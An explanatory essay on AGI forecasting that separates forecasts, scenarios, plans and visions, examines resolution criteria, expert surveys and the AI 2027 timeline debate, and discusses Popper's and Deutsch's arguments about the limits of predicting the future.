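# Whether AI timelines and post-AGI futures can be described concretely, and what such descriptions are for

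## Forecasts, scenarios, plans and visions of life after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within a decade, and there is a sizeable literature about it. Some authors forecast when AGI will arrive, and others narrate the years around its arrival, occasionally month by month. Others recommend treaties or delays, or describe the society that might follow, sometimes centuries later. Critics object that nobody could check most of this, or that societies can only respond to change as it comes.

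### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

People use the term AGI to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. Under one, AGI is a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Under a stricter one, it must match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is based on a score from test batteries borrowed from psychology. On these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined only by its consequences, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

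The forecast date for AGI can shift by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would call both milestones AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. This definition requires both generality and a high level of intelligence, which Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as AI that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. It sets a much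 higher standard for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because humans with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by first building one.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated AI milestone, such as 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2035. Two timelines can look opposed and both be right if they concern different milestones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it enters widely used products and, later, when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045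 may therefore not disagree. The productivity gains from electricity appeared in American manufacturing two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so the gap for AI could be much shorter.

### Four kinds of description

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, and events can show how accurate it was. A timeline is one kind of forecast. A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, not necessarily the most likely one. A plan is a sequence of actions that its authors recommend. A vision describes a state of society that its authors think is worth reaching. These are easiest to tell apart by what would count as failure for each.

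| Kind | Example | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "Superintelligence by 2030 has probability 40%." | events differ |
| Scenario | "Suppose two states race." | it is incoherent, or teaches nothing |
| Plan | "The two states should sign a treaty." | people follow it and do not get the result |
| Vision | "A good society keeps its options open." | people would not want it on reflection |

The forecast in the table is hard to refute. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, the forecaster can reply that they gave that outcome a 60% chance. A single outcome makes such a forecast look better or worse but doesn't refute it. A long run of forecasts can show that a forecaster is unreliable, because about four in ten of the events they call 40% likely should happen. No such run exists yet for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

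Unlike a forecast, a scenario that begins "Suppose two states race to build AGI" is not proved wrong if no race takes place. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and attaches no likelihood to it. A story in which both states keep their laboratories perfectly secret, yet each answers the other's breakthroughs within a week, does not meet this definition unless it explains how they learn of those breakthroughs, for example through spies. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI scenarios with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners choose these because they are plausible, consequential and require preparation, without first agreeing on how likely they are. Even a consistent scenario fails if officials who read it understand the race no better and would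 prepare for it in the same way.

The treaty sentence is barely a plan, because it includes no dates, inspectors or penalties. Even with those details, it would rely on a conditional forecast that could turn out false, namely that the race slows down if the two states sign and comply. Ordinary forecasts give little help in judging this. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker almost no information about whether a particular action would change that chance. If the states never sign, the plan is untested, which is different from having failed. But a plan that no government would ever adopt is still flawed, because it leaves out how governments would come to adopt it.

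The history of utopias suggests that visions can be mistaken and are not just matters of taste. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, notes that many ideal societies since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to later readers. His alternative is an intermediate society that keeps options open and is on track for a near-best future without having fixed what that future is. Still, reflection is the least definite of the four tests, because it does not settle whose reflection counts or how long they must reflect before the answer stands.

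Researchers in other fields made similar distinctions well before the current interest in AGI. In *Crafting Sustainability Visions*, a dissertation centered on city planning in Phoenix, Arizona, Iwaniec (2013) defines visions as desirable future states, scenarios as possible ones and predictions as likely ones, and separates a vision from the pathway that leads to it. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, starts from whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. These questions correspond roughly to forecasts, scenarios and plans, while visions address whether the target is worth reaching.

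In practice these terms overlap, so a reader can't tell from the word "scenario" in a title which test to apply. Iwaniec treats visions as a subgroup of scenarios. The IPCC recognises "normative" scenarios, which combine a chosen future with the actions that might achieve or avoid it, and are therefore close to plans. *Scenario types and techniques* extends the word to some predictions, while acknowledging that early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would have objected.

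### One sentence, four readings

Grammar is also little help in telling forecasts from scenarios, plans and visions. Someone might mean "In the year 2500, nobody works for a living" as a forecast. Neither the speaker nor the listener will live to see whether it is right, but the listener should still ask how probable the speaker thinks it is and what the estimate is based on.

The same words could open a scenario. The writer would suppose that nobody works for a living, then work out who owns the machines, how anyone comes to afford a house near the sea, and what people compete over instead. The sentence is useful here if the answers are consistent with each other and surprise somebody, regardless of how likely the scenario is.

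When a finance minister says it while introducing a public investment fund, it states the target of a plan, as when a company announces that it "is carbon neutral by 2040". The right way to challenge it is to ask whether the planned steps would reach the target, since the fund might grow as intended for centuries and still leave most people in need of wages.

A speaker may instead be offering a vision of life after AGI, and the question is then whether people would want that world after thinking about it. Plenty of people might not, because work gives many of them company and standing as well as money. Someone who longs to quit their job may feel differently about a society in which nobody's labour is needed.

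People can argue about a description of life after AGI while one attacks it as a forecast and the other defends it as a vision, and this happens in published disputes too. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, not a date they claimed to know. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, followed it with *AI 2040* (2026), a story it labelled a recommendation and not a prediction. Scott Alexander called it a wish list and a positive vision in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One reader objected that the story assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028. If *AI 2040* were a forecast, that would be a reason to lower its probability. Against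 a plan, the objection has force only if the AI Futures Project has no account of how to win those leaders over.

Some people criticize visions as unrealistic, but specialists disagree about whether a vision should be realistic. Iwaniec reports that some of them consider "realistic vision" a contradiction in terms, because they think a vision should be free and idealistic. Iwaniec still includes plausibility among ten qualities of a good vision.

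Authors can also use these labels to avoid criticism. An author whose forecast turns out wrong may say afterwards that it was only a scenario, and one whose plan would not work may say that it was only a vision. The remedy is to state in advance which label applies, and to label each claim separately because a long document usually mixes several kinds.

### Three horizons

How much readers can rely on a forecast, scenario, plan or vision depends on how far ahead it looks. That distance is measured from the arrival of AGI rather than from today, so the boundaries between nearer and more distant periods have no fixed dates.

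Forecasters can extrapolate from existing trends to describe the years before AGI. Genewein and colleagues combine three of these trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms. Any of the three trends could slow, but the companies and governments involved are familiar, and people can check a forecast for next year while they still remember who made it.

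The decade after AGI is harder to forecast because AI that does research speeds up further progress, while each new advance takes more effort than the last. Which effect dominates depends on the difference between two growth rates, and Genewein and colleagues stress that nobody can measure that difference reliably at the outset. Errors compound, so someone who overestimates yearly growth by a factor of two is wrong by a factor of about a thousand after ten years. They warn that a median prediction may therefore be of little use for decisions. They also doubt the common picture of AGI as one large step, and think a series of upheavals may be more accurate. Scenarios and plans are more useful than point forecasts for this decade.

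Extrapolation fails altogether for the centuries beyond. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of physics and computation, but these limits rule out some futures without determining which one will happen. Visions work better than forecasts at this distance because people alive now can already consider whether they would want the society described.

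### What anyone can check, and what anyone can choose

Forecasts, scenarios, plans and visions of life after AGI all raise the questions of whether anyone can check any of their claims, and whether planners can choose that future or only respond to it as it arrives. If nobody can choose, plans and visions are useless and only forecasts are worth having. Planners who can choose still need claims they can check in order to learn whether they are choosing well.

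Scepticism about using long-range visions to guide choices predates the debate about AGI. Iwaniec names the political scientist Charles Lindblom as an influential advocate of "muddling through", which means making small adjustments without a long-range picture, but argues that complex problems need goals as well. MacAskill holds that the transition to superintelligence will be too fast and too large to muddle through. Sarma and colleagues take a position in between, advising people to prepare responses for several futures and decide in advance which signs should prompt a rethink, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

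After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even mastering it would not prove AGI. Musser writes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. A forecast of "AGI by 2026" could therefore count today as correct, far too late or still unfulfilled, depending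 on a definition its author may never have written down.

Descriptions of what people could choose to do have become just as concrete. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind the proposal believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to get ready. People disagree about whether governments could carry out such a delay, and governments may not have long to decide. Early in 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of the companies building these systems, put AGI one to four years away. Sarma and colleagues warn that on such a schedule, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

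## What an AI timeline states

The sentence "There is a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030" gives an event, a probability and a date, but not the resolution criteria, which are the rules set in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Listeners supply their own criteria, so two people can hear the same sentence and picture events that are decades apart. A full timeline, which gives probabilities for several dates, needs the same criteria for every date.

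Many timelines also depend on an unstated condition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty that delayed AI by ten years would not prove them wrong, because they would no longer apply.

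### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check whether resolution criteria are clear enough by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but has no judgement. A description of an event passes the clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could say whether the event happened without asking what any of the words mean.

People often find out late that a question is too ambiguous to settle. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. As *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts, it was still unclear near the deadline how to settle the bet, because "regularly" and "restaurant" could each mean several things. Even complete knowledge of restaurant menus would not have shown which meanings applied, so an arbiter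 had to decide.

Even a clairvoyant couldn't say when AGI will arrive without asking what the term means. Suppose she knows that in 2030 one AI system will do 85% of office tasks better than the people now paid to do them, at twice the cost. To say whether this is AGI, she would have to ask whether 85% is enough, whether it should be a share of tasks or of wages, and whether the cost matters. Defining AGI as AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do doesn't settle the question, because people could still disagree about what counts as "nearly all".

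"Full automation of labour" does somewhat better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. This allows no exceptions, so there is no percentage to argue over. But respondents had to ignore aspects of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Somebody must then decide whether that covers priests, nannies or professional footballers, and the clairvoyant cannot, because the decision takes judgement. "Could be built" is also hard to check, because if nobody ever builds a machine surgeon, there will be no record of what one would have cost.

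The AI Futures Project's definition of an "Automated Coder" has the same problem: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Since no company has to make that choice, the clairvoyant would need to know what the company's executives would have done if they had to choose, as well as everything they did.

A milestone based on tasks comes closest to passing the clairvoyant test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. A forecaster can ask when METR will first publish an estimate of at least eight hours at an 80% success rate, and a clairvoyant could answer by looking up the date. The question still needs a rule for how to resolve it if METR changes its benchmark or stops publishing.

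Even a clear criterion can measure the wrong thing. Sarma and colleagues consider defining AGI by the amount of computing power used to train a system. Officials could observe this more easily than intelligence, but it does not determine what a system can do, and companies could stay just under the threshold. Similarly, a model that reaches METR's eight-hour mark might be unable to run a small software firm. Forecasting platforms face this trade-off all the time because they need criteria that someone can check, and a checkable target is usually narrower and easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' timelines look shorter than those from surveys. On Metaculus, one of these platforms, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

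### Seventy years between tasks and occupations

A survey from late 2023 shows how much wording can change an answer. The research group AI Impacts contacted people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. That response rate is ordinary for a large expert survey, but the other 85% may have thought differently. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The "median" they report is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%.

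One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 people who answered it gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The 774 people who answered a question about full automation of labour gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation.

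These results are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. In both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The milestone for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Picturing a robot surgeon may have made full automation seem further off. The word "occupation" may also have made people think of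 physical work more than "task" did. Some respondents may have imagined machines replacing people, despite being instructed otherwise.

Sarma and colleagues make that last misreading when they write that the 2116 estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were told to disregard deployment. When comparing the two dates, Sarma and colleagues also describe the earlier milestone in words from an older survey, which require machines only to do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than doing every task better.

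The wording of the question affected the forecasts even when the event stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of the participants how likely a milestone was within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that do every task better, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. Nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally, and the 2047 forecast combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

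The change between surveys is more trustworthy than the dates. In 2022, researchers answering the same question gave 2060. Even the more conservative half of respondents in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from all respondents in 2022. The wording had not changed, so it cannot explain this shift, though it could explain the gap between tasks and occupations.

### What the LEAP panel forecasts

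More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026.

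LEAP's definition of AGI answers many of the clairvoyant's questions. The system must be commercially available. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote on the same page describes the bar as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.)

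The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would come before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Because the experts' dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (50% of 80%), and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since multiplying the medians of two sets of answers isn't strictly valid, but it is closer to what the experts said than "AGI by 2050".

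LEAP's panellists are forecasting deployment as well as capability, because the system must be commercially available. An AGI that a company kept in-house, for the legal, regulatory or strategic reasons that Sarma and colleagues mention, would not meet LEAP's criteria. Whether such a system should count depends on what the forecast is for. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what AI can do, because dangerous capabilities can matter before a system is sold, while labour policy can wait for signs in the economy. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

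LEAP will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it exists, so forecasters have to predict their colleagues' votes as well as the technology. The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed how much difference this can make in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would call it rapid 90% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it was not. Their forecast that the panel will say "rapid" should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

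The example came from a real mistake in reporting an earlier LEAP question, which asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after titotal and another reader complained. It defended the use of votes, because people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been, and without a vote nobody could score the forecasts. titotal suggested asking for both the chance of rapid progress, to learn what experts believe, and the share of votes, to score their forecasts. Asking both seems right for AGI too, since panellists could keep voting no for years after most other people had stopped arguing about whether it had arrived.

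The panel's forecasts for software tasks avoid the problem. Asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The panel also forecast what METR's 80% measure would reach by the end of 2026, which can be checked much sooner than a forecast of "AGI". The measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median and not far below the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

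### The most likely year and the middle year

Even with clear criteria, people often reduce a timeline to one year, which they can choose in more than one way. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later or never, with no later year above 20%. The mode is then 2027 and the median is 2030.

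| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year | The same, once 2027 has passed without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% | 34% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% | 46% |
| Later or never | 43% | 100% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Both come from the same forecast, which gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster has to spread that year's 20% over the remaining possibilities, as in the last column, which moves the mode to 2028 and the median beyond 2030. A newspaper could report that the forecaster had pushed AGI back, although the forecaster had only updated on an outcome they had given an 80% chance.

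Many readers also took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction, although Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A note added to the scenario's foreword on November 22, 2025 gives 2027 as the authors' modal year at publication and describes their medians as "somewhat longer". In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

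The note did not prevent further confusion. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the old mode with newer figures that were not modes. One was Kokotajlo's new median, the end of 2030. Another was the date their computer model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years since AI 2027 was published, and Lifland's, now the start of 2035, by about three and a half. Both shifts were smaller than a comparison with "2027" suggests.

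The press wasn't solely to blame. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. *AI 2027* also mixes the two measures. The year 2027 was a mode, but the speed of events within that year was roughly a median guess. In the scenario, AI goes that year from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, but that one could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever" for timelines. Although the title had room for only one year, the foreword could have given the rest of the distribution from the start.

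### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the years before 2029

In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed timelines with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree mainly about how likely it is that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

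They differ mainly over a premise called the software-only singularity. Suppose AI companies have a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI systems might still use these resources more efficiently to do AI research, producing even better systems in a repeating loop. This loop could stop early or continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil describes the second case as something like ten years of progress in six months, and thinks the available evidence doesn't justify giving it a high probability.

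Kokotajlo's reasoning has two steps. He thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that they may do it in 2028 or 2029 otherwise. After that, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. To see how much can depend on the second step, suppose both men gave an 80% chance to full automation of AI research in time. If Kokotajlo then gave a 70% chance to a large acceleration, his total would be 56%. If Erdil gave 25%, his would be 20%. (These numbers are only an illustration. Neither man broke his estimate down in this way.)

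Their headline figures are also less exact than they look. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of the software-only singularity within the next three years, or by late 2029. Patel's version sets the deadline almost a year earlier and adds that AI would surpass every human expert as a result. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", but Kokotajlo's own estimate for 2027 was that the automation of AI research is "slightly more likely than not". Kokotajlo also made his gloomiest claim conditional, saying that humans will probably lose control in a couple of years unless someone slows the AI companies down substantially.

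Older forecasts on a related question were closer to Erdil's view. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports how likely people thought a threefold acceleration would be if AI systems outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. They therefore doubted even a threefold speed-up, which is far smaller than the twentyfold one in Erdil's description. But they answered in 2025, when the AI systems they had seen were much weaker. They also agreed that AI systems beating humans at day-long research tasks would tell them little. Many of them already expected this by 2027, so it would not settle the dispute between the two sides.

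Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is consistent with his 2040 median for full automation if his distribution has an early bump and a long tail. If an explosion would soon lead to full automation, another 30 percentage points have to fall between 2029 and 2040 for the total to reach 50%. That is less than 40% of the cases without an early explosion.

According to Patel, the two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that civilisation needs a sensible plan in either case. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a precaution is useful only if an explosion comes. At a 50% chance of explosion, it is worth taking if the harm it would then prevent is more than twice as great as its drawbacks. At 20%, the harm has to be more than five times as great. If an explosion could mean losing control of the world's most powerful technology, many precautions would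 be worth taking at either probability, including drafting a treaty and no longer antagonising China in case a treaty is needed. Patel says both men favour the latter. They can still disagree about measures with larger drawbacks, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

### Whether such numbers are only betting odds

A sceptic could say that "over 50%" and "around 20%" are only the odds at which two people would bet, since there is no record of many civilisations building AI from which to calculate how often an intelligence explosion follows. Kokotajlo's past forecasts give this view some support. AI Futures Project infers from a forecast he made in 2018 that his median for AGI was then about 2070. It was around 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before it moved later again. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, but a shift of forty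 years in less than three suggests that the 2070 estimate contained very little information.

People can score these forecasts against what happens, so they aren't empty, though the sceptic is right that they are betting odds. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Erdil says 20%, he scores 0.04 if there is no explosion before 2029 and 0.64 if there is one. Kokotajlo, taken at exactly 50%, scores 0.25 either way. The method rewards honesty, because someone who believes the probability is 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying 50% to sound more alarmed.

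A single result would be fairly weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. On these figures, an explosion is 2.5 times as likely if Kokotajlo is right, and its absence is 1.6 times as likely if Erdil is right. Scoring the forecasts also requires an event that passes the clairvoyance test, and "an intelligence explosion" does not. Some of Erdil's predictions for 2027 come much closer to passing. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If "any" and "roughly" were defined a little more precisely, people could check both predictions within about a year.

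Forecasts of distant events are hard to score because the outcomes take so long to arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that betting markets work poorly over decades, because bettors cannot get their money back until someone settles the question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements, which gives results now. At best, this partly substitutes for scoring against outcomes, since a forecaster can be excellent at predicting a consensus that turns out to be wrong.

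Odds can guide action before anyone has checked their accuracy, as the arithmetic about precautions shows. A government that refuses to use a number still has to decide whether to prepare, and not preparing makes sense only if it thinks the chance is low or the preparations cost too much. Writing the number down at least lets other people argue with it. This approach works only for events that somebody can describe in advance.

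## The argument that the far future cannot be foreseen

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that it is logically impossible to predict the course of history. He was arguing against "historicism", the belief that history follows laws towards a destination that social scientists can work out in advance. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism was a leading example. Popper's argument also poses a problem for descriptions of life after AGI, because that life would depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

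### Popper's premises

Popper summarized the argument in his preface, and the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his steps. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism fails without one.

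The premise about the influence of knowledge is hard to deny. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from trends in population and resources but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. In McDonough's other example, Marx's own books supplied the knowledge that spoiled his prediction, because they told capitalists what might bring them down and so gave them a chance to change their practices. A forecast of an AI disaster could fail in the same way, by persuading governments to prevent it.

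Most of the dispute concerns the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper thought the premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have explained in 1900 how a nuclear reactor works would already have made the discovery rather than predicted it. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. In work published in 1982, he offered a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

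That result concerns self-prediction, so it doesn't rule out one mind predicting what another will discover. A mathematics teacher can often tell what a pupil will work out next week, because the teacher already knows it. An AI system far ahead of human scientists might similarly predict their discoveries, but not its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper applied the result to whole societies. A society that includes its most advanced AI has no outside mind that already knows what it will discover.

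Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has made his premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. A professor would be correct to tell a class that they can't know the right answers to questions they don't know the right answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Whether the future holds discoveries that nobody anticipates is a matter of evidence. The article expects that it does, because the past has held so many. That seems reasonable, but it is an inference from experience, so it doesn't provide the "strictly logical reasons" that Popper promised.

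People can also predict that somebody will make a discovery without knowing what it will consist of. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Popper's argument implies that nobody can write down such a design early, but it doesn't rule out predicting that an engineer will find one. Most AI timelines are predictions of this sort, because "AGI by 2030" specifies a result but not a method. The argument therefore has much less force against timelines than against detailed accounts of what people will do, believe and invent once AGI exists.

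Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses long in advance only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Modern society has none of these features. He also thought historicists had confused laws, which hold universally, with trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. The tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute" that some AI forecasters extrapolate is a trend. It continues only while investors pay for more hardware and researchers find better algorithms, and finding better algorithms is itself growth of knowledge. Popper accepted that observing trends can be useful in practice. Extrapolating one for two years is less risky than extrapolating it for fifty, but neither extrapolation rests on a law.

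### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and follower of Popper, calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. A good explanation is one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it set out to explain. In *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview with Joe Walker, Deutsch gave the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could produce energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power.

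Deutsch then supposes that this forecaster had somehow known about nuclear power. The forecaster might have concluded that the world would need much less fossil fuel by the middle of the century, and that there would be no global warming. This would also have been wrong, because the forecaster could not have foreseen the environmental movement that opposed nuclear energy. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge, including mistaken ones. So knowing one important fact about the future may not help much if people's reactions to it depend on ideas they don't yet have. The same difficulty may affect accounts of life after AGI, which often take a technical change as given and work out how society would respond.

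Even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if nobody learns how to move the planet and decides to do it. Deutsch thinks moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition, whereas human knowledge is already affecting the Earth's atmosphere. How far ahead we can foresee something therefore depends on how much new knowledge can affect it, and the number of years is only a rough guide to that. People in an unchanging empire could correctly expect their great-great-grandchildren to suffer the same diseases they did, as long as the empire lasted. If AI systems ever did ten years of research in six months, a forecaster who used to see about ten years ahead might see only six months ahead.

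Deutsch applies the same limit to probabilities. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" that new knowledge will significantly affect. When Walker asked about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, Deutsch answered that people should not use such numbers to set priorities. He accepts a probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because astronomers can calculate it from a good explanation, but he thinks there is no way to estimate the probability for objects from the distant Oort cloud.

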